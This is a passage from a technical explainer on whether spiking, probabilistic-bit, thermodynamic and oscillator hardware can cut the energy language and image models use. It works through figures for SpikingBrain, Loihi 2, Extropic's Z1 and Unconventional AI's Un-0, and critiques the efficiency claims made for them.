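If the average is 1.5, then the threshold is 0.5 and a value of 2.4 becomes 5 spikes. Sending five spikes would take five time steps, so the method encodes the count in binary instead. Five is 101 in binary, which takes two spikes over three time steps worth 4, 2 and 1.

Spike coding and 8-bit weights together lowered the smaller model's average test score from 70.0% to 68.8% and the larger one's from 73.0% to 71.3%. Each value needed 1.13 spikes on average, and 18.4% of values needed none. The smaller model began its answer to a million-token prompt 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5 on H100s. The often-quoted speed-up of more than 100 times, for 4 million tokens, is an extrapolation.

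That speed comes from simpler forms of attention, which any chip could use, and not from spikes. GPUs process the spike counts as ordinary integers, and Pan and colleagues report the same speed with and without spike coding. The simpler forms of attention also retrieve information less reliably. In a test on a smaller model, a similar mixture of attention types found a fact hidden in 8,000 tokens only 44% of the time, against 98% for full attention.

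The energy savings are estimates calculated from published figures for an old 45-nanometre process. An 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ, so 1.13 additions take 0.034 pJ. An ordinary 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ, 43 times as much, and an 8-bit one takes 0.23 pJ, 6.8 times as much. Most of the 43-fold gain therefore comes from using 8-bit integers, which GPUs can also use.

These figures exclude memory. In the earlier example with 64 long conversations, a 6.8-fold saving on arithmetic would cut energy per token by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. A chip serving one user could also skip reading the weights for silent values, but that would avoid at most 18.4% of the reads. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real savings would be smaller still. Memory delivers weights in blocks, so a chip often must fetch unneeded weights along with the rest, and the circuits that detect and route spikes also use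 energy.

### New results in 2026

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a second version of the model, with 5 billion weights, and a circuit to run its matrix multiplications. In a detailed simulation of a 28-nanometre process, the circuit drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an ordinary 8-bit design at the same clock speed, and took up 71% less area.

This 47% saving is in power, so the energy saving depends on how long each design takes. The spiking circuit processes each 8-bit number one bit at a time, in seven steps. If the ordinary design does the same work in one step, the spiking circuit uses about 3.7 times as much energy.

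In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain, with energy use up to 13 times lower than that of 4-bit versions of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, at similar quality. They allow negative spikes, which halves the number of time steps, and clip more values to zero so that fewer neurons fire. They present the model as inspiration for future chips, so the 13-fold gain is best read as a projection. If that gain covers only arithmetic, it too would cut total energy by a factor of at most 1.3 in the same example.

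The same paper cites a separate result in which several Loihi 2 chips used up to ten times less energy than edge GPUs. That would be a substantial improvement on the 2025 measurement, though the baseline is again a small GPU.

### Why the advantage shrinks

Spiking activity tends to rise with task difficulty. Yan and colleagues trained the same network to sort pictures into 10 or 100 categories, counted its spikes, and used their formula to calculate its energy use relative to an equivalent ordinary network.

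| Categories | Time steps | Accuracy | Neurons active per step | Energy relative to ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |
| 100 | 3 | 63.2% | 7.1% | 1.26 |
| 100 | 5 | 71.4% | 9.5% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 7 | 72.5% | 10.7% | 2.27 |

The spiking network used less energy in only one of these cases, by 1%, and its accuracy there was almost ten points lower than with five steps. SpikingBrain has a milder version of the same trade-off, in which lowering its threshold raises the average score from 67.4% to 69.4% but reduces the share of empty time slots from 73% to 66%.

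Sending spikes farther also takes more energy. Delivering SpikingBrain's 1.13 spikes to the next core at 3 pJ each would take 3.4 pJ, a hundred times the energy of the addition they trigger. The chip has to use each delivered spike for hundreds of neurons to make that overhead small.

Batching makes it harder for spiking chips to save energy, because sharing each read of the weights among requests removes most of the energy that silent neurons might have saved. In one typical case, Yan and colleagues find that spiking saves energy on a single request if signals travel less than about half a step between cores on average. With 64 requests, the limit falls to 0.05 steps. Real systems average 0.64 to 1.5 steps, which is above both limits.

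A batch also leaves fewer weights to skip, because a chip can skip a weight only if the matching value is zero for every user in the batch. If SpikingBrain's zeros were independent between users, the share of weights the chip could skip would fall from 18.4% with one user to 3.4% with two and 0.6% with three.

Ordinary chips can also take advantage of zeros. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing spiking transformers, points out that a chip that multiplies one bit at a time can skip the zero bits, much as a spiking chip skips silent neurons. SpikingBrain's binary coding works in nearly the same way. In STEP's energy model, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for computation than an ordinary low-precision one, but more once memory access was included.

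### The case for different models and smaller devices

Supporters of spiking chips reply that researchers should test them with models designed for the hardware, not with transformers converted into spikes. The Loihi 2 model is the best example. Its fixed-size memory stays beside the neurons that use it, so it uses the same energy per token after 16,000 tokens as after 500. But this constant energy use comes from the model's design, which ordinary chips can also run, so a fair test would run the same model on a small GPU with equally good software.

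Olin-Ammentorp argues that industry is already improving multiplication as fast as it can, and that brain-inspired research could contribute more by combining dense, cheap memory with computing and by building machines that keep learning. Such machines could work outside data centres, in settings where requests can rarely be batched. The earlier estimate for Qwen 3 32B on a B200 was a fixed 9.9 J per step plus 0.13 J per request. A chip without the fixed energy would be 77 times as efficient when serving one user, but only about 1.15 times as efficient when serving 512. A spiking chip could compete when serving one user, but so could any chip that keeps its weights in place, such as Taalas's HC1.

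Phones, robots and other battery-powered devices usually serve one person, who wants quick replies. Loihi 2 took 99 milliseconds to start answering a 500-token prompt, compared with 659 for the Jetson. But at 17 watts, the 24-chip system would drain a typical 15-watt-hour phone battery in under an hour, so it would need much lower idle power.

The case for spiking chips is strongest in devices that spend most of their time waiting for something to happen. Speck, a spiking vision chip that Xu, Qiu and colleagues cite, draws 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical tasks. A different group, Xu and colleagues at Arizona State University, also found in a survey of AI hardware that the savings are most dependable in always-on sensing, where data arrives as occasional events. Language models rarely get such data, because every token of a prompt or an answer sends new values through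 every layer.

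## Can noisy or oscillating circuits replace the arithmetic altogether?

Nobody has yet run a useful language model on noisy or oscillating circuits. The startup Extropic estimates that its noisy chips, alongside ordinary ones, could run a small experimental language model on less than a hundredth of the energy an H100 would use. But the ordinary chips would probably do most of the computing. Unconventional AI's oscillators exist only in simulation and produce small pictures instead of text.

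### Letting the hardware find the answer

A digital chip computes an answer by carrying out a list of operations. The machines in this section instead consist of many simple connected elements, which influence each other until they form a pattern that serves as the result. The strengths of the connections, called couplings, take the place of weights. Developers train the machine by adjusting the couplings until it produces the patterns they want.

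GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) describes a chip from the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University that works on Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The chip's voltages settle into an answer at room temperature, without a digital processor stepping through the calculation. The prototype handles 96 variables, but the fastest reported result, one microsecond, comes from a simulation of a larger circuit.

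Circuits that settle into a stable state suit problems that have a best answer. A generative model has to produce many different answers to the same request, so some designers want circuits whose state keeps fluctuating.

### Bits that flip at random

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Its neighbours set the odds:

chance of being 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−input))

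The input is a fixed bias plus the couplings to the neighbours that are currently 1. An input of 0 gives a 50% chance, +1 gives 73%, and −1 gives 27%.

Take two p-bits, each with a bias of −1, and a coupling of 2 between them. While the first is 0, the second has an input of −1 and a 27% chance of being 1. While the first is 1, the second has an input of −1 + 2 = 1, and its chance rises to 73%. If the two keep updating in turn, they spend their time as follows:

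| First p-bit | Second p-bit | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 36.6% |

The two p-bits agree 73% of the time, although each spends half its time at 0 and half at 1. Reading them at a random moment draws a sample from this table, and changing the coupling changes the table. Physicists call such a network an Ising model. Updating each bit according to its neighbours is called Gibbs sampling.

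UC Santa Barbara's *Probabilistic Certainty* describes a machine that uses the same method to draw black-and-white digits on a 28-by-28 grid, with one p-bit per pixel. The standard training method strengthens the coupling between two pixels if they are on together more often in the training images than in the machine's own samples, and weakens it if they are on together less often. After enough corrections, the samples look like digits.

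The university's machine makes about 60 billion random decisions a second, and in less than a day it completes training that would take an ordinary computer several months. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a related project that spreads a million p-bits over more than one chip. The digit-drawing machine imitates its p-bits on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are digital chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. Its results therefore support the method but give little evidence of how much energy a chip could save by using natural noise.

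### Extropic's Z1

Extropic makes its p-bits from the thermal noise of ordinary transistors, so the chip gets its randomness without calculating it. The company tested these circuits on a chip called X0. Extropic (2025) reported that the circuits worked and that its models of the noise were largely correct, but that X0 was too small to be commercially useful.

Its successor, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits on a chip less than 12 millimetres across, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026). Each p-bit connects to 16 neighbours. Two connected p-bits shouldn't update at the same moment, because each update depends on the other p-bit's current value. The chip therefore updates its p-bits one group at a time, with no connections inside a group. Extropic gives a sampling rate of more than 50 million per second and a power draw of less than one watt. It has finished the design and plans to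 give early users access in 2027.

Since each coupling joins two p-bits, the chip should have about 2.2 million couplings. Extropic's floorplan lists only 215,904 coupling parameters, so either about ten couplings share each parameter or the figure is a misprint.

If every p-bit updates 50 million times a second, Z1 makes 13.5 trillion updates a second, and each takes at most 0.074 pJ. An update combines up to 16 inputs, so that is about 0.005 pJ per input. An H100 at its advertised 8-bit peak uses about 0.7 pJ for a multiply-add, 150 times as much. This comparison overstates Z1's advantage, though, because a p-bit produces only a random 0 or 1 where the H100 produces a number.

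### Turning random bits into a language model

The layers of a language model need definite numbers. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a September post introducing the company's first language models for Z1, describes how to get them by averaging. The system holds a p-bit's inputs steady and reads it many times, and the share of 1s approaches the probability in the formula above. This probability is a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve, which is what a unit in many neural networks calculates. Extropic also combines several p-bits into a bundle that represents a low-precision whole number.

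Averaging takes time and energy. After *n* independent readings of a p-bit, the share of 1s is typically off by up to 0.5 ÷ √*n*. With 256 readings, the error is about 3 percentage points, or half a step on a 4-bit scale. Each additional bit of precision takes four times as many readings, as it does with thermal noise in analog arrays. At 0.074 pJ per update, 256 readings take 19 pJ.

The models also have to fit the chip's sparse wiring. Each output of a layer in Z1T depends on four inputs, each with a 4-bit weight, whereas an output in an ordinary transformer may depend on thousands. FPGAs on the same board carry out the operations that don't suit Z1, and the two kinds of chip pass data back and forth as each token moves through the layers.

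Extropic replaces ordinary attention too. Its first released model, Z1T-0, combines information from nearby tokens and keeps a running summary of everything before them, according to the model page for mlx-community's *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, a version for Apple computers. The model therefore has no KV cache that grows with the conversation, which removes a large use of energy. But a running summary is a poor way to recover a particular name or number from a long document. SpikingBrain's developers, who also simplified attention, saw a similar weakness in their retrieval test.

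Extropic trained versions of Z1T with different sizes, amounts of training and numbers of connections. Their errors fell predictably with more computation, much as they do for ordinary transformers. MindStudio's *Extropic Z1* interprets Extropic's chart as showing that the sparse models need roughly ten times as much computation to match GPT-2, a 2019 model. Charts of this kind usually show training computation, so the penalty in inference could be different. If it is also tenfold, Z1 must be more than ten times as efficient per operation to save energy at equal quality.

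Z1T-0's text is well below the standard of current models. mlx-community describes the Apple version's output as "short and repetitive", and that version picks the same tokens as the original when both always choose the most likely one. The model has four layers and about 1.24 billion weights, but 1.235 billion of these are in two tables. One table turns each of 50,257 possible tokens into a list of 12,288 numbers, and the other turns such a list back into a score for every token. This leaves at most about 10 million weights for the sparse layers that Z1 is supposed to run.

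### What the hundredfold estimate covers

Extropic estimates that Z1 chips and FPGAs together would use less than a hundredth of the energy an H100 uses in decode. This figure is calculated, because no Z1T model has run on a Z1 chip.

The shape of Z1T-0 suggests that p-bits contribute little to it. For each new token, the model looks up one row of the first table but multiplies by all 618 million weights in the second, which accounts for at least 98% of its multiply-adds. The second table is an ordinary dense matrix with 12,288 inputs for every output, so it can't fit wiring that gives each p-bit 16 neighbours. This agrees with MindStudio's statement that the helper chip uses over 95% of the system's energy.

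Suppose the system uses a hundredth of the H100's energy, and the FPGAs account for 95% of that. The FPGAs then use 0.95% of what the H100 uses, and the Z1 chips use 0.05%. Even p-bits that used no energy would raise the gain only from 100-fold to about 105-fold.

The hundredfold gain also becomes hard to explain. An FPGA is not normally a hundred times as efficient as a GPU at the same matrix multiplication. Either the estimate leaves out the large output table, or the H100 in the comparison wastes most of its energy.

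Such waste is quite possible with a model this small. In the Loihi 2 tests described earlier, an H100 serving one user used 5.5 J per token to run an ordinary transformer with 370 million weights. Reading those weights at 16 bits each should take only about 0.07 J. A competing machine could therefore use nearly eighty times less energy per token than the H100 in that test just by avoiding idle power and other overheads, without any advance in arithmetic. Running many requests together on the H100 would also remove much of this waste.

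The H100 will also be about five years old when early users receive Z1. By the earlier estimate for DeepSeek R1, a hundredfold gain over the H100 would be a seven- to ninefold gain over Nvidia's Rubin. Using Nvidia's most favourable figure for the older GB300, the gain over that chip would be only twofold. These ratios come from much larger models and may not hold for one as small as Z1T-0.

### From ten thousand to a hundred

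Extropic's best-known figure is much higher, at up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs "for the right workloads". The claim dates from 2025, when the company proposed a design that would match GPUs on image benchmarks with a ten-thousandth of the energy, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Extropic News & Updates*. X0 was far too small to test the claim. Extropic attributes the results to "a Z1-like chip", but Z1 did not exist yet.

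Small image generators suit p-bits much better than language models do. Each pixel can have its own p-bit, and a random sample is the desired output, so the chip doesn't have to average many readings to get a number. A language model also needs a lot of ordinary arithmetic. If that arithmetic takes 1% of the GPU's energy and stays on conventional circuits, the overall energy saving can't exceed a hundredfold, even if the p-bits use no energy.

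A language model uses randomness only at the end of each step, when software picks the next token from a list of probabilities. Choosing among 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16 random bits on average. The billions of multiplications that produce the probabilities involve no randomness, so generating random bits with less energy hardly reduces the total. This weakens one of Extropic's main arguments, that generative AI is probabilistic and should therefore run on probabilistic hardware. The argument is stronger for models that Extropic designs around sampling from the start, and the company expects such models to replace transformers on its chips eventually.

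### Inverting matrices with heat

Normal Computing, a company in New York, uses thermal noise for a different calculation. Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* describes the prototype it has built, in which small circuits are joined by coupling circuits of adjustable strength. The noise makes the voltages fluctuate, and the couplings determine how much each voltage fluctuates and which ones move together.

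If the couplings represent a suitable matrix *A*, then once the circuits reach thermal equilibrium,

average of (voltage *i* × voltage *j*) = *kT* × (entry *i*, *j* of the inverse of *A*)

in suitable units. For example, let *A* have 2 in both diagonal places and 1 in the other two. Its inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. So each voltage should fluctuate with an average square of 0.67 *kT*, and the two should tend to move in opposite directions, with an average product of −0.33 *kT*. The operator measures the voltages many times and reads the inverse from the averages, without the usual steps of elimination and division.

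Precision again takes a lot of work, since the operator needs some 20,000 independent measurements to get an average square right to within about 1%. Matrix inversion is useful in optimisation and in some training methods, but a language model multiplies by matrices during inference and rarely has to invert one. Normal Computing's prototype is therefore evidence that noise can be used for linear algebra, but not direct evidence about energy per token.

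### Whitelam's images from noise

When thermodynamic hardware computes at equilibrium, its operator can change the numbers in a problem but not the type of problem, and reaching equilibrium can be slow. Stephen Whitelam of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wanted the hardware to do more. In a paper published in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2026, he applied the idea behind diffusion models to circuits that are still far from equilibrium.

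A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual destruction of an image. Whitelam's version starts from the Langevin equation of 1908, which in words is

change in each element = push from the couplings + random kick from heat.

Whitelam first gradually destroys a set of training images with noise. The equation gives the probability of every small step, and he uses those probabilities to calculate the couplings most likely to produce the same steps in reverse. A circuit with these couplings, started from pure noise, should gradually produce an image. He says "you get the noise for free" in such a circuit, whereas an ordinary diffusion program has to generate it artificially.

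He tested the method in a numerical simulation with images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Live Science reports that such a computer could use orders of magnitude less energy than typical AI systems, though nobody has built one that generates images.

Simple calculations can give enormous savings for a machine of this kind. If an image has 784 pixels and each exchanges about *kT* of energy with its surroundings a thousand times while the image forms, the total at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. The faster digital diffusion model in the UCLA comparison described earlier needed at least 7 mJ for a handwritten digit, about two trillion times as much.

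Reading out the result would remove most of this advantage. If each analog-to-digital conversion took 6.5 pJ, as in the analog arrays, reading out 784 pixels would take 5 nJ, more than a million times the energy of the process itself, and the gain would fall to a factor of about 1.4 million. It would fall to about 20,000 when compared with the simple nine-layer digital network that the UCLA researchers also tried, which needed at most about 0.1 mJ. That would still be remarkable, but it excludes the energy used by the circuits that set the couplings, and the task is one of the easiest in machine learning.

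Whitelam doesn't expect the engineering to be simple. He compares conventional computing to an ocean liner that ploughs through the waves at great expense. Computing at thermal energies, he says, is like crossing the same ocean in a dinghy, which is "much more difficult".

### How oscillators hold a pattern

An oscillator, such as a metronome, repeats the same cycle, and its phase is its position in that cycle, measured as an angle. Two metronomes on the same table affect each other through the table's movement. Depending on how strongly they interact, they may keep their own rhythms, swing together or swing in opposition.

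Unconventional AI uses the Kuramoto model of such systems. The phase θ of oscillator *i* changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural frequency and *K*ᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator *j* pulls on it. A positive *K* pulls the two phases together, and a negative one pushes them apart.

With two oscillators and the same coupling *K* in both directions, subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate at which the gap between their phases changes:

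rate of change of gap = (ω₂ − ω₁) − 2*K* sin(gap)

Suppose the natural frequencies are 10 and 11 radians per second. The table shows how the coupling determines the outcome.

| Coupling *K* | What happens | Final gap between the phases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Too weak to hold them together | None, because the gap keeps growing |
| 1 | They lock, nearly in step | 30 degrees |
| 5 | They lock more tightly | About 6 degrees |
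| −1 | They lock, nearly opposed | 210 degrees |

A developer can therefore choose the coupling to get a desired gap. With thousands of oscillators, the couplings can steer random starting phases towards a complicated pattern, such as one encoding a picture.

Real oscillators would vary slightly from chip to chip. In this example, if the second oscillator ran 1% fast, the 30-degree gap would widen to about 34 degrees. Developers would have to tune each chip or train models that tolerate such differences.

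### How Un-0 makes a picture

Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes an image generator that uses this equation. The process has four steps:

1. The program gives a large pool of oscillators random phases.
2. A smaller group of oscillators, with phases that represent a category such as "volcano" or "jellyfish", pulls on the pool. The pool does not pull back.
3. The oscillators in the pool also pull on each other for a fixed time, while their phases move towards a pattern that suits the category.
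4. The program records all the phases, and a trained digital decoder turns them into the colours of the pixels.

Training sets the couplings and natural frequencies as well as the decoder. The company released six models, with 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators (SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026)). It trained them on two standard picture collections: CIFAR-10, which has ten categories at 32 by 32 pixels, and a version of ImageNet with over 1.2 million pictures at 64 by 64. The scores below, which Live Science reports, are Fréchet inception distances (FIDs). An FID measures how much the generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The number of couplings is the square of the number of oscillators in the pool.

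| Pictures | Oscillators | Couplings | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 17 million | 8.76 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 6,656 | 44 million | 8.41 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 16,384 | 268 million | 6.74 |

These scores are comparable to those of well-known generators when they first appeared, including Google's BigGAN and OpenAI's iDDPM. The company cautions that differences in testing make the comparison approximate. At the larger sizes, quality also improves slowly as couplings are added. On ImageNet, six times as many couplings lowered the FID by only a fifth.

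A simulation on conventional computers can show how good Un-0's pictures are without showing how much energy a real chip would use. Unconventional AI still believes that Un-0 "validates" the idea that physical hardware can run modern AI more efficiently.

Oscillators are expected to save energy because they all act on one another at once. A digital chip simulating them has to add up the effect of every pair at each small time step. The identity sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) = sin θⱼ cos θᵢ − cos θⱼ sin θᵢ reduces this to two multiplications by the coupling matrix, which for the largest model use about 0.4 mJ per time step at the H100's advertised 8-bit peak. The oscillators would in effect carry out the same multiplications continuously. But a future oscillator chip should be compared with the best digital generator of similar pictures, because someone trying to save energy on a GPU would not simulate oscillators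 on it.

The decoder also limits the gain. For the thousandfold gain the company wants, the decoder, oscillators and readout together could use at most 0.1% of a conventional generator's energy. The readout is the smallest problem of the three, since measuring 16,384 phases at 6.5 pJ each would take only 0.0001 mJ.

Unconventional AI believes it can build the oscillators from standard chip circuits. The Next Web reported in June that the company planned to release schematics soon but had given no date for commercial hardware. Connecting every pair of 16,384 oscillators would take 268 million couplings, and doubling the number of oscillators would quadruple that. Larger models will therefore probably need sparser wiring, like Z1's.

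A separate group has used coupled analog oscillators for the first layer of an image-recognition network. AIP's *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) reports energy use thousands of times lower with the oscillators, but the saving for a whole network depends on how much of the energy that layer used.

### From small pictures to large language models

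Oscillators can contribute to a language model, at least on a tiny scale. *KOLM-Hybrid-1*, an experimental model with 17 million weights, uses simulated Kuramoto oscillators for part of the work of a transformer. Trained on simple children's stories, it reached a perplexity of 14.8, slightly better than the 15.2 of an ordinary transformer of about the same size. This one experiment suggests that oscillators can process text without an obvious loss of quality, but popular language models are thousands of times larger and have to handle much more than simple stories.

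Size is a serious problem for Z1. Extropic plans a cluster with a billion p-bits, which would take about 3,700 chips and provide some 8 billion couplings. The earlier 70-billion-weight example model would need about 32,000 chips even if each coupling could replace a weight. In practice it would need more, because ordinary models have far more connections per output than Z1 allows.

At one watt each, 32,000 chips would draw 32 kilowatts. If each layer needed 256 readings at 50 million a second, it could take a new token about every 5 microseconds. With all the layers working on different tokens at once, the cluster could produce nearly 200,000 tokens a second, at 0.17 J per token. The GPU in the example uses 0.11 to 0.17 J for weights and arithmetic at a batch size of 64, so on these assumptions Z1 would save nothing in a busy data centre. With one user, only one of the model's 80 layers could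 work at a time, because each token depends on the one before. A token would then take about 0.4 milliseconds and, if the idle chips kept drawing full power, about 13 J. The GPU uses about 2.3 to 6.6 J with one user, so Z1 would save energy in that case only if its chips drew much less power when idle. Better p-bits or models that need fewer readings would improve the result, and each Z1 chip may draw well under a watt.

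These figures also leave out the KV caches, which Z1T avoids only by giving up ordinary attention. Un-0 doesn't need a cache because it starts each picture from only the category and some random phases, whereas a chatbot has to base every token on all the text before it.

The developers accept many of these limits. Unconventional AI acknowledges that conventional generators produce better pictures and use their parameters more efficiently, and says that closing the gap with new algorithms and models is "the work ahead". Extropic calls Z1T an initial study and says it designed Z1 before it considered running transformers. It is using the results to plan later chips, and suggests that GPUs could replace the FPGAs. Whitelam notes that thermodynamic computing is only a few years old and that early machine learning also began with simple tasks.

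Their reply is reasonable about quality, since image generators improved enormously after BigGAN and new architectures deserve time to do the same. It is less convincing about energy, because better models won't help much if most of the energy goes to the ordinary chips around the p-bits or oscillators, and moving more of the work onto the new hardware means giving up more of what makes transformers useful. Extropic has published Z1T-0's weights and training code, so once early users have Z1 boards, they can measure the combined power draw of the p-bits and FPGAs while the model generates text, and run the same model on a fully loaded GPU for comparison.
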